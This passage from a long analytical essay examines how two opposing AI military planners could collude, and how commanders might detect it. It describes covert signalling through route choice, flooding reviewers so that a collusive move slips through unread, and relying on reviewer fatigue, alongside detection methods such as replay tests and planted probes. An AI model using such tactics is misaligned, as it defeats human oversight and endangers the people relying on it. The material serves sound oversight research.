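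Disclosing the logs after the conflict avoids most of the secrecy problem, and investigators could then spend years studying a complete record. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) objects that audits after the fact detect collusion but do not prevent it. The prospect of an audit may deter a company that fears a fine, but it would deter an AI planner only if the planner had been trained to avoid penalties. The findings would mainly help whoever was considering using the same model next. Both sides would also have to keep their logs intact until the audit, and the losing side may have destroyed its own.

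The remaining tests are ones that one side can run alone, and they are more promising than they first appear. The partner-outsider test needs only the listener's recorded inputs and the ability to replay them. The southern commander has both for the southern planner, so he or she can check how it responds to northern moves without the north's help. The northern commander can do the same for the northern planner.

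A commander can also test whether a planner is sending secrets through its choice of route. The northern commander replays an old night, changing only one secret, such as the date on which the guns will move. If the planner switches from the ridge to the orchard when it had no proper reason to consider the guns, that is strong evidence that it is signalling. The replay keeps any shared secret number the same, so it can expose a planner whose routes look evenly split over a thousand nights. The commander would need to replay each version several times to allow for random choices, and the test could fail if the planner could tell a replay from a real night.

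Ghanem notes that a monitor could do more by injecting probes than by watching passively. In the valley, the monitor could flip a coin each evening to decide whether to include a fictitious raid in the northern planner's information. No spy or scout could know how the coin fell. If southern troops pull back more often when the northern planner has been told of a raid, the information must have come through that planner's moves. If the south responds correctly 90% of the time, about eight nights would be enough for odds of 20 to 1, but at 60% it would take about 150. Many of the southern planner's warnings would also turn out to be false, giving it less reason to trust later ones.

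The planted raid has drawbacks too. Patrols will be worse on nights when the planner works from false information. An honest planner may also change its route because it expects a raid, and an honest enemy may infer from the change that a raid is planned. The commander could instead plant a detail that should not affect the patrol, but a colluding planner might have no reason to pass it on.

None of these tests would catch two planners that avoid the river bank without signalling. In the simulated market, sellers with a shared bonus and neutral messages also produced a gap of zero. The commander can instead go back to counting proposals, using a planner from a different maker as the standard. If that planner, given the same information, proposes the bank on a quarter of nights, an honest planner with the same habits would leave it out for 16 nights in a row only about 1% of the time. Such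 a run would show that the planner being checked avoids the bank, though it might just be more cautious than the other one. The commander could then ask for a patrol there without settling whether the planner is colluding or just cautious.

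## How volume, delay and fatigue weaken review

If the planner proposes only one patrol a night, the northern commander can spend an hour on the proposal and another replaying old ones. If it also proposed where to send each drone, when to move a sentry post and which road a supply truck should take, proposals would arrive all night. The commander would have less time for review, and some proposals would have to wait for a decision.

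### A queue with one reviewer

Suppose the commander takes two minutes on average to decide, and so can handle 30 proposals an hour, and that 24 arrive. The commander is then busy for 48 minutes of each hour, which looks manageable. But proposals sometimes arrive in clusters and some take much longer than two minutes, so a queue builds up. The average latency, meaning the time between a proposal and the decision on it, is

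W = 1 / (μ − λ),

where μ is the number of decisions the reviewer can make per hour and λ is the number of proposals that arrive per hour. Here W is 1/(30 − 24) of an hour, or 10 minutes. The proposal spends eight of those in the queue and two with the commander.

The formula assumes a single reviewer who takes proposals in order and never speeds up. Proposals arrive at random around a steady average, and decision times follow an exponential distribution, which has many short decisions and a few very long ones. λ also has to stay below μ, or the queue grows without limit. Under the same assumptions, the chance that a decision takes longer than t hours to arrive is e^(−(μ − λ)t). The last column of the table applies this to moves that are useful for only 20 minutes:

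| Proposals per hour | Average latency | Decisions that come too late |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 4 minutes | under 1% |
| 24 | 10 minutes | 14% |
| 27 | 20 minutes | 37% |
| 29 | 60 minutes | 72% |

Going from 24 proposals an hour to 29 adds about a fifth to the work and makes the latency six times as long. (The real share of late decisions would be somewhat lower if the commander threw out expired proposals unread, because the rest would move up.)

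Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula for the wait before a decision starts:

ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × m.

Here ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy, m is the average decision time, and c is the standard deviation of decision times divided by their average. The exponential case has c = 1, which gives a latency of 10 minutes at 24 proposals an hour. If every decision took exactly two minutes, c would be 0 and the latency would fall to 6 minutes. If most decisions took seconds and a few took very long, with c² = 4, the latency would rise to 22 minutes. A commander who examines a few proposals closely therefore delays the others, even if the average decision takes no longer than before.

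Splitting the 24 proposals evenly between two officers cuts the average latency sharply, to 3.3 minutes, without either of them hurrying.

### When a proposal expires

A supply truck's route may still be worth approving an hour late, but a drone sent after a moving patrol has to leave within minutes. Targeting and trading decisions can allow far less time. The side reviewing the proposals needs a rule for those that expire before anyone decides.

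Under one rule, a proposed move goes ahead unless the commander objects in time. If 24 proposals arrive an hour and each is useful for 20 minutes, 14% of moves would go ahead with no decision from the commander, who would still formally have a veto. At 29 an hour, most of them would. A colluding planner could exploit this by sending a burst of routine proposals followed by a collusive one, so that the collusive move goes ahead unread.

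The other obvious rule is to wait for the human. Software developers can usually tolerate the delay. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a second AI model checks the agent's actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent stops and turns to the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, and the program ends if no user is there to ask. The developer only loses some time, but in the valley the southern patrols keep moving while the northern ones wait.

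Delay also helps AI systems that collude by holding back. If the northern planner scores best on quiet nights, it can fill the commander's queue until every proposed raid has expired. Its log would show that it proposed many raids and that the commander was too slow to review them.

A third possibility is to replace expired proposals with a standing plan that the commander approved earlier, such as "if there is no decision by two o'clock, patrol the road." As with the fallback in the referendum model, a stronger standing plan leaves a colluding planner less to gain from a missing decision. But the commander can only approve standing plans for situations they can foresee, and proposals with a short useful life tend to address unforeseen ones.

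### Why each side is tempted to hurry

The useful life of a northern proposal depends partly on the south. Suppose any southern move makes a pending northern proposal out of date, and the south makes s moves per hour at random times. On the same assumptions as before, the share of northern proposals that are still current when the commander decides is

1 / (1 + sW).

With a latency of 10 minutes and three southern moves an hour, 67% of northern proposals are still current when the northern commander decides on them. If the south shortens its review and makes 12 moves an hour, that falls to 33%. To get back to 67%, the northern commander has to cut the latency to 2.5 minutes. With 24 proposals an hour, that means deciding each one in 75 seconds on average instead of 120.

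Faster northern moves then make more southern proposals out of date, so the southern commander has the same reason to hurry. If speed matters more to each side than the quality of its review, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and both sides end up with weaker vetoes and neither gains a lead. Colluding planners could start the process by proposing many small moves. Each commander would see the enemy speeding up and conclude that they had to keep pace.

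People cut review short even when no one is trying to weaken it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that 80 of the 290 problem reports it examined involved users who had approved everything automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

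Reviewers seem to make worse decisions when they have less time for each one. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application when they are promoted. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. Bartolucci and Vivo add that a reviewer with a long queue may be right to check less. Every minute spent on one proposal delays all those behind it, so in their model the best policy under congestion is to let more low- and medium-risk items through unchecked. The commander could make sensible choices all night and still let more of a colluding planner's proposals through unchecked when the valley is busiest.

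### What repeated approval does to attention

The queue formula assumes that people review the hundredth decision in the same way as the first, which is optimistic. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects, using 11,429 reviews from about seven months. Overall, the approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. It rose by 9.1 percentage points for code from GitHub Copilot and by 3.8 for code from another agent, Devin, although the margin of error for Devin includes no change. Among reviewers whose approval rate moved by at least 5 points, 65% moved towards approval.

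Better code could explain this, and Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality directly. They suspect habit for two reasons. Reviewers wrote 22% fewer comments per review as they gained experience, and the ones who became more approving cut back most. Approval of human-written code in the same projects also fell over the same months. The typical review took 13.5 hours to arrive instead of 3.9, which the researchers attribute mainly to longer queues. A side that judges its review by latency could therefore mistake a delay for careful checking.

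Approval rates are even higher for small, frequent requests. Anthropic, which develops Claude Code, says users approve 97% of its permission prompts. This doesn't prove carelessness, because nearly all the requests may be safe. Anthropic therefore also ran a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task and, partway through, one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

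Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most of the prompts with its automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. It had a commercial interest in the comparison, and the testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects. Real commanders would presumably do better than 13.6%. The decline within a session is harder to explain by low stakes, because the stakes were the same throughout. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. A patrol route is more like a plan than a single computer command, so the commander may stay alert when reviewing routes but approve drone movements with little scrutiny.

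Experienced users of AI agents approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agents more often, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). They may be watching the work as a whole and stepping in when something looks wrong. This could help a commander notice an abandoned river bank, which no single approval would reveal.

### When more review makes things worse

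In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) argues that sending every action to a person for review can be less safe than sending only some. Turan wrote 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, many of them deliberately difficult, and labelled each by hand as safe, in need of approval, or forbidden. Fixed rules and a language model then scored their risk. These scores are real measurements, but the human reviewer is simulated. The reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first C reviews, then loses 2 percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%.

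| Reviews before fatigue begins (C) | Safest share of actions to send to the reviewer | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed when the reviewer gets everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

This study assumed a fatigue curve instead of measuring fatigue in people, and Turan says the peak follows from that assumption. The three "reviewers" who disagreed about which actions were risky were language models playing different characters. The result shows what would happen if people tire in roughly this way, and the decline in Anthropic's test suggests that they might. The study doesn't show where the peak would lie for a real commander.

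Turan also simulated an attack that buries one malicious action among routine ones. With C at 25 and a policy that sends 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 routine actions were enough to get the malicious one through 40% of the time. When the policy sent only 26%, the attack failed until there were about 100 routine actions. The valley's planner decides how many moves it proposes, so it could try the same attack. It would need to do so only for a move that an alert commander would reject, such as leaving the convoy without guards.

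### Looking for something rare

Collusion may also be rare, and people often miss rare things even when looking for them. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for targets in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. They may miss even rarer targets much more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched luggage for illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

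Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that when targets are rare, people become much more willing to answer "nothing there", while their ability to tell a target from other objects hardly changes. Professional searchers, such as radiologists and airport screeners, did not differ reliably from novices. Smaller studies reported bigger effects, which suggests publication bias, so the true shift is probably smaller than the average across these studies.

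The reviewer in the earlier example flags 60% of signals and 5% of innocent moves, but those rates may change as signals become rarer. A commander who has approved hundreds of honest proposals will probably flag a smaller share of both, raising fewer false alarms but missing more of the signals.

Researchers disagree about how easily people can correct such misses. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people often just answer too quickly and catch the mistake if they can change their last answer. A side could apply this by holding each approval for 30 seconds so the commander can withdraw it. But *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes several remedies tried by Wolfe's group, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having them search in pairs. Only adding bursts of frequent targets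 with feedback helped, and it also produced more false alarms. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses to wandering attention, which a forced pause wouldn't obviously cure.

Reviewers of AI proposals may also relax because of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system's output too readily. Reid and colleagues warn that people may then stop forming their own view of the task. The northern commander who reads the planner's reasons before looking at the map is likely to see the map the planner's way. Over months, staff who only approve routes may lose the ability to plan one, which they need to notice that a better route is missing.

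### Obvious errors and disguised signals

All of this evidence concerns things that a reviewer could recognise, such as a tool in an image or a command that deletes files. A signal in a good move is a different problem. Bartolucci and Vivo's model has a convenient way to express the difference. They write the chance of missing an error after r minutes of review as

p(r) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞)e^(−κr),

where p₀ is the chance of missing it with no review, p∞ is the chance that remains after unlimited review, and κ is the reviewer's skill at checking.

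If an AI proposes a route across the north's own minefield, with p₀ = 1, p∞ = 0.05 and κ = 1 per minute, the commander misses the danger 63% of the time after half a minute of review, 18% after two minutes and 6% after five. More time does not help the commander detect a signal hidden in the choice among four equally good routes, because p∞ equals p₀. If the commander flags 5% of all proposals on a hunch, they miss 95% of such signals whether they review for half a minute or an hour.

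*Errors in visual search* found a similar division in experiments. People missed clearly visible targets almost at random, so the same person might find the target on another try. They were more likely to miss hard-to-see targets consistently. A second officer checking the same proposals may catch the first officer's random slips, but has little chance of catching something both would miss every time. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an agent's action may lie outside the action, and for a well-disguised signal it always does.

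More time does help if the planner has to propose a slightly worse route to send its message, since an officer with an hour to review the plan might find the better one.

### Spending the reviewer's time better

A side can reduce its reviewers' load by approving low-risk moves automatically. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that confining its agent to a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where it can do little damage, and automatically approving its actions there cut the number of approval prompts by 84%. The same cut would reduce 24 proposals an hour to about four. This trade-off is good for stopping harmful moves but bad for stopping signals, because a planner can put its messages in the harmless moves that people no longer review.

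Approving whole plans instead of single steps has a similar weakness. If the commander approves a week of patrols "by any of the four routes", the planner can send 14 bits under that one approval, two through each day's choice of route. If the plan fixes all seven routes on Monday, the planner can still send 14 bits, but only about what it knew then.

Reviewing a random sample in depth fits the problem better. Suppose an officer spends ten minutes on each of a random tenth of proposals and one minute on each of the rest. At 24 proposals an hour, this takes about 46 minutes of work, slightly less than spending two minutes on every proposal. If the officer recognises a signal 60% of the time in a deep review, a planner that signals 38 times has about a 90% chance of being caught at least once. The sample has to be random, and the planner must not know which proposals are in it.

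The 60% is the weak point, because looking at a disguised signal for ten minutes achieves no more than looking for one. The officer can instead use the ten minutes for the replay test, which runs the planner again with one secret changed and doesn't depend on anyone spotting a suspicious route. The deep review checks the planner rather than that night's route, so it can take place after the patrol has left and add no delay. A review that late can't stop the sampled move, so moves that could lose the convoy still need a proper check beforehand.

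Reid and colleagues suggest testing whether reviewers are paying attention by adding known-bad proposals to the stream and counting how many they catch. Airport security already does this by inserting images of guns and explosives into the X-ray pictures of real bags. If the northern commander catches 40 of 50 planted errors, the true detection rate is probably between 67% and 89%. Adding one planted proposal for every 20 real ones would raise the load from 24 proposals an hour to 25.2 and the average latency from 10 minutes to 12.5. The system also has to make sure that no planted proposal is carried out.

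Such tests may improve detection as well as measure it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students search for a letter T that appeared in 10% of displays. About half the students saw 50 extra displays, all with a T and feedback, scattered among the 250 real ones. The others got their 50 extra displays in one block halfway through, and only half of those had a T. Both groups found more of the real targets with the extra displays than without them. In a second experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often it appeared in the extra displays. Officers who practise on planted minefield routes will therefore get better at spotting minefield routes. But nobody can plant a realistic collusion signal without knowing the planners' code, and a commander who catches 95% of obvious errors might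 wrongly conclude that they would also catch collusion.

Capping each reviewer's load limits volume directly. Reid and colleagues recommend a maximum for each reviewer, set by risk and time period, and tracking how long proposals wait, how long reviewers look at them and how often reviewers overrule them. When the load exceeds the maximum, the system has to slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. At a cap of 15 proposals an hour, the commander's average latency falls to four minutes, and a planner that floods the commander with routine proposals uses up its own allowance. A colluding planner could still fill that allowance with routine patrols and leave no room for raids, so the commander should reserve part of it for moves that the staff request.

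Slowing the planner also limits how much it can signal, even if no one detects the signals. If each move can carry 2 bits, cutting the rate from 24 moves an hour to 15 cuts the limit from 48 bits an hour to 30. Adding reviewers relieves fatigue but doesn't limit signalling, because it lets the planner return to 24 moves an hour.

If only one commander caps the number of moves per hour, the rival gains an advantage by moving faster. The two commanders could agree on a cap, which each could partly verify by counting the other's executed moves. An agreement to spend two minutes on every decision would be much harder to enforce, because neither commander can see how long the other takes to approve a move.

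## Review of military moves

A rested reviewer with a short queue can still approve moves that help the enemy, because those moves may look like ordinary fighting. Generals on the Western Front had this problem with their own infantry in the First World War. In many quiet sectors, opposing units avoided killing each other, sometimes for months, although the high commands on both sides wanted them to stop. *The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984) describes this "live and let live" system, drawing on a 1980 book by the sociologist Tony Ashworth, who had gathered diaries, letters and memoirs from nearly all of the 57 British divisions.

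By the definition used for the two planners, this was collusion, since the soldiers coordinated with the enemy for their own ends and against the wishes of their commanders. Axelrod treats each sector as a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two battalions. Let T be a battalion's payoff on a day when it shoots to kill and the enemy holds back, R when both hold back, P when both shoot to kill, and S when it holds back alone. Axelrod ranks these T > R > P > S, so on any single day a battalion did better by shooting to kill. But the same battalions faced each other day after day. If one breach would end the restraint for good, holding back pays when

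δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P),

where δ is the weight on the next day's payoff, as in the calculation for two firms. With invented payoffs of 5 for T, 3 for R and 1 for P, δ has to be at least 1/2.

### What headquarters could see

Early in the war, some units arranged truces by shouting or signalling. Headquarters easily stopped these with orders, courts martial and punishments for whole battalions. Unspoken restraint lasted longer. Either side could have shelled the other's ration wagons, but mostly did not, because the enemy would have shelled theirs in return.

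Other units kept firing but made their fire harmless. One British gun fired at the same spot at seven every evening, and some German soldiers crawled out beforehand to watch the shell burst. The political scientist Yvonne Chiu adds in *Conspiring with the Enemy and Cooperating in Warfare*, published by the Institute for Advanced Study, that patrols chose routes on which they wouldn't meet, or pretended not to see each other. From a distance this looked like fighting, and units could report when it happened, how long it lasted and how much ammunition they had used, but the shelling was regular enough that the enemy knew when to take cover.

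A gun that always fires at seven should be easier to catch than a planner that hides messages in its choice of route, because messages need variety, while a warning relies on a regular pattern that shows up in a firing log. If an honest crew picked one of 12 hours at random each night, the chance of firing at the same hour seven nights running would be about one in three million. Headquarters had at least some of the data for such a check. However, a crew could have honest reasons for a fixed hour, and Axelrod says senior officers found it hard to tell who was shooting to kill.

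Asking for proof did not solve the problem either. One unit kept a coil of enemy wire and sent headquarters a piece whenever it had to prove that it had patrolled no man's land.

### Why raids were harder to fake

According to Axelrod, raids finally destroyed the system. Headquarters ordered groups of 10 to 200 men to kill or capture enemy soldiers in their own trenches. A successful raid produced prisoners, and a failed one produced casualties that proved the men had tried. Opposing units could not fake this evidence together, because they could not exchange live soldiers or dead bodies.

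The British command ordered raids to show its French allies that it was doing its share, not to end the truces. But the truces had depended on each side being able to predict the other, and after a raid neither side knew what to expect.

Raids also changed how retaliation worked. Units had often sent back two or three grenades for every one they received, but many shots missed, and whoever started the exchange could let it drop. Suppose each reply does three-quarters as much harm as the attack before it. The whole exchange then does 1 / (1 − 0.75) = 4 times as much harm as the first attack. Once headquarters controlled the size of retaliatory raids, units could no longer let an exchange drop. If each reply is 1.2 times as large as the attack before it, the tenth reply is about six times as large as the original raid.

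Chiu gives a slightly different sequence, in which the high command took more direct control in the second half of the war, partly by ordering raids, and soldiers adapted by making their aggression a ritual. Raids may therefore have ended the truces mainly where headquarters kept ordering them.

Headquarters had made two changes at once by both checking the results and choosing the moves. A commander who can only veto a planner's proposals can check the results but can't choose the moves.

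### What carries over to AI planners

The two planners in the valley also face each other night after night, and they may be scored on something other than what their commanders want, much as a battalion wanted to survive while its general wanted to wear down the enemy. A planner that proposes shelling the same crossroads at the same hour every night is the direct equivalent of the evening gun.

First World War generals, though, mostly gave broad orders and read reports afterwards, while the northern commander reviews each proposal before anyone acts on it. The trenches are therefore better evidence about the weakness of a side's own reports than about the weakness of a veto.

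Soldiers held back because they could be killed. An AI planner faces no such danger, which makes it more like the artillery than the infantry. The gunners were further from enemy fire and had less to gain from a truce, so the infantry gave them food and asked the artillery observers not to start trouble. Once, when German shells interrupted a friendly exchange, a Saxon soldier shouted an apology and blamed the Prussian artillery. A planner would need another reason to hold back, such as a training score that rises when patrols come home unharmed. A separate planner for the artillery, whose score didn't depend on patrol losses, would have less reason to hold back.

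The apology also suggests some sympathy between the two sides, and Axelrod argues that cooperation made soldiers care more about each other's welfare. There is no good reason to assume the same would happen between planners.

Length of contact is harder to compare. Chiu says that such truces did not develop outside trench warfare, which kept the same small units opposite each other. A fast campaign against moving targets offers fewer chances to learn the enemy's habits. But a single AI planner could cover a whole front for years, and so face its rival for much longer than any battalion did.

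Battalions changed places with the ones behind them about every eight days, but the departing soldiers told the new arrivals about the local understanding. Even without that handover, rotation might not have been frequent enough to end it. If an uninformed unit took over with a probability of 1/8 each day, δ could still be as high as 7/8, above the threshold of 1/2 in the example. The northern commander could use a planner from a different maker each night, with no notes handed over.

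One of the commanders might not want to stop the collusion. Axelrod describes the war as close to zero-sum at the national level, where one side's loss was the other's gain. The Allies expected to win a war of attrition even if both sides lost equal numbers of men, so by that reasoning a quiet front helped Germany. All the high commands still opposed the truces because they believed in constant attack. In the valley, a commander who is content to wait may gain from restraint that hurts the other side, and would then have little reason to help investigate it.

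### Human approval in 2026

Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (CNN) that the United States used AI more in its 2026 war with Iran than in any earlier conflict. Anthropic's model Claude helped sift satellite images, intercepted signals and other data for possible targets. The Maven system puts such targets into a workflow for commanders to consider.

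The best available figure for the pace of strikes comes from Michael Kurilla, a retired general who oversaw the American bombing of Iran in 2025. He said Central Command had built a system that let it strike over 1,000 targets every 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, and that his successor was using the same system in 2026.

Several people can review targets at once, so each approval can take longer than that. With ten reviewers on duty around the clock, each would have about 14 minutes per target. The figure leaves out the time reviewers spend on proposals they reject. The Pentagon does not appear to have published how many reviewers there are or how long they take.

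The best-known figure for time per approval comes from an Israeli intelligence officer quoted by the Israeli magazine *+972* in April 2024. He said that early in the Gaza war he had spent about 20 seconds on each target proposed by an AI system called Lavender. At that speed, one person could get through 1,000 targets in under six hours. The Israeli army disputed the magazine's account of the system, and the figure does not show how long American approvals take in 2026.

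American officials say people remain in charge. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI does not make lethal ones. A Pentagon official gave a similar assurance in Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Bloomberg also reported that the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. The new text describes humans initiating actions in current practice, and AI initiating them in future systems while humans monitor. A human reviewer would then have to notice a bad move and stop it, instead of approving each move beforehand. The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output.

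Military Times reported that Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She said that AI had cut some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and that the person approving a strike may lack the information, time or ability to challenge the recommendation. Another witness, Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, warned that a small change in a statistical system's input can substantially change its output.

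Chapa's warning matters for the replay test because a planner that switches routes when the commander changes one secret may be signalling, or it may just be unstable. The commander should therefore also change harmless details and see whether the route changes as often as it does when the secret changes.

The hearing also covered a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on the first day of the war. The strike killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. US military investigators said American forces had probably carried it out, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by the time of the hearing. The public therefore could not tell whether AI had contributed or what the person who approved the strike had seen.

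### Rules on human judgement

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase has never had a clear definition, as the Arms Control Association points out in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

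The directive applies only to weapon systems, and it excludes unarmed vehicles and cyber capabilities. A planner that only proposes patrol routes would probably fall outside it. The status of targeting software is less clear. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that software that selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system.

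For the weapons it does cover, the directive requires realistic tests against enemies who adapt and take countermeasures. These tests sensibly prepare for an enemy that tries to defeat the system, but they could miss an enemy system that cooperates with the one being tested. Testers could add a simulated rival that answers restraint with restraint and see whether the planner starts to hold back.

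On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September, but as of early December no revised directive appears to be public. The memorandum also directs agencies to bring in advanced models from several suppliers, with the stated aim of avoiding dependence on a single one. Having several models would also make it easier to compare one planner's proposals with another's.

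A draft defence bill that a Senate committee finished in June would go further by requiring covered systems to let human operators intervene and to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would also have to record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. For a replay test, those records would have to include everything the planner knew at the time. A commander looking for collusion would also want to know which targets the planner had considered and left out.

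Rules are of limited use if nobody monitors the systems afterwards. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that helps teach staff about the Pentagon's AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts by February. The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage, but a side would need continuous monitoring to spot a pattern like the evening gun.

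### What a colluding planner could propose

Nobody has documented a case of two opposing military AI systems colluding, in Iran, Ukraine or anywhere else. The accounts of AI in the Iran war concern American systems, so it isn't clear that there was a rival AI planner to collude with. The rest of this section is a thought experiment.

Suppose the northern planner in the valley now proposes artillery and drone strikes as well as patrols. It could help the southern planner in at least four ways:

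| Choice | What the northern commander sees | How it helps the southern planner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target | A strike on a known supply depot | The south has already emptied it |
| Timing | A strike at seven, when the light is good | It always comes at seven, so troops take cover |
| Route | A patrol with good cover | It never meets a southern patrol |
| Restraint | No strike on a drone workshop, because civilians live nearby | The workshop keeps running |

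A careful commander could approve every one of these moves. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, explains that under British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether it would be wise. The strike on the depot could pass both reviews. To find the collusion, someone would also have to ask why the planner had put the depot ahead of the workshop.

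Restraint is the hardest of the four to challenge, because the commander wants the planner to warn of risks to civilians. Treating every such warning as a sign of collusion would get civilians killed. It would be better for a separate team to assess a random sample of the targets the planner left out. If the team finds a real danger to civilians at a target, leaving out that target was right, even if the planner was colluding.

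A planner that picks many targets a day can signal far more than one that picks a single patrol a night. Suppose 1,500 targets are equally acceptable and the planner picks 1,000 of them for the day. Its choice could carry up to about 1,370 bits, enough for 137 positions on a grid of 1,024 squares. The southern planner could read all of this only if it knew the full list and saw every strike, so the real figure would be much lower. Even so, the reviewers would be judging targets one at a time, rather than the whole selection that contained the message.

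### Judging results instead of proposals

Strikes on empty depots look better as proposals than as results. Suppose 70% of an honest planner's strikes destroy something useful, but only 40% of a colluding planner's do, because it gives the enemy time to move. The commander knows both rates and starts with no evidence either way. The number of strikes the commander has to check for average evidence of 20 to 1 depends on how reliable the damage reports are and how many strikes the collusion affects:

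| Situation | Strikes to check |
| --- | --- |
| Collusion affects every strike, and all damage reports are right | 16 |
| Collusion affects every strike, and one damage report in five is wrong | 45 |
| Collusion affects one strike in ten, and all damage reports are right | 1,400 |

A side that makes 1,000 strikes a day and checks a random 5% would reach 45 checks within a day and 1,400 in four weeks. The fast pace weakens each approval, but it also produces evidence faster. That evidence would show only that strikes were failing more often than they should, not that the AI systems were colluding, because an enemy with good spies or better camouflage would produce the same numbers.

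Review also requires people to do the checking. At the September hearing, Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment asked to what extent the Pentagon was verifying the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. Military Times also described an inspector general's review that found problems in the Pentagon's work on civilian harm. The department had lost or reassigned staff and stopped funding a platform for the data.

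The incident with the coil of wire shows that the proof has to come from somewhere the planner and its unit can't control, and it should be impossible to prepare in advance. After the patrol leaves, the northern commander could pick one of 50 numbered posts along the river bank at random and ask for a photograph of it with a code issued the same night. This check would have foiled the soldiers with the wire.

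Even independent proof may be easier to fake in a war fought with machines. Prisoners and bodies were convincing because no unit would hand over its own men to keep a truce. Old trucks and cheap drones are easier to give up. The southern planner could propose parking worn-out trucks as decoys, which armies do for good reasons, and the northern planner could propose destroying them. Satellite images would confirm the damage, so the northern commander would have to consider the trucks' value to the enemy as well as the number destroyed.

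Rewarding results can also make the fighting worse. Let a be the south's losses and b the north's. Suppose the northern planner's score is a − wb and the southern planner's is b − wa, where w is the weight that each gives to its own side's losses. The two scores add up to

(1 − w)(a + b).

If w, the weight on a planner's own losses, is 1, the two scores always add up to zero, so no arrangement can raise both. If w is more than 1, both planners can gain by reducing losses, which gives them a reason to hold back. If w is less than 1, both can gain by increasing losses. If w is 0, the planners score only on enemy losses, so both could gain by exposing their own soldiers to the other side's attacks. The enemy losses would be real and easy to verify, but both commanders would be worse off.

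Most commanders care more about their own soldiers than about killing the enemy's and would welcome some mutual restraint, so setting w to 1 would misrepresent their priorities. The northern commander should instead try to give the northern planner their own weights, including a weight for civilian harm. However, the commander can't set the southern planner's weights, and the formula leaves out ground, time and everything else the two sides are fighting over.

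Some of the most important results of a military move take a long time to appear. Summers points out that a lawful strike can turn a third party against a settlement, divide a coalition or lose an army the help of local people. A planner that scores well on destroyed trucks may be causing such harm every week. A successful move can also be underrated, because a patrol that keeps the enemy away from a river bank without firing a shot has no proof that it did so.

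An AI can also signal to a rival through its choice among equally good patrol routes. Checking results does not detect this, because the patrol succeeds equally often on each route.

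## Review of trades and prices

Many orders on an electronic exchange are out of date before a person could read them, so they can't be held for review the way a military patrol can. Suppose a trading firm's system sends 1,000 orders a second and a reviewer needs two seconds for each. The firm would need 2,000 reviewers working at all times, and every order would still arrive two seconds late. Most of those orders would be worthless by then, because rival systems respond in thousandths of a second or less.

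### Limits in place of a veto

People at trading firms set limits in advance, and software checks each order against them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, which requires brokers to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that look like mistakes.

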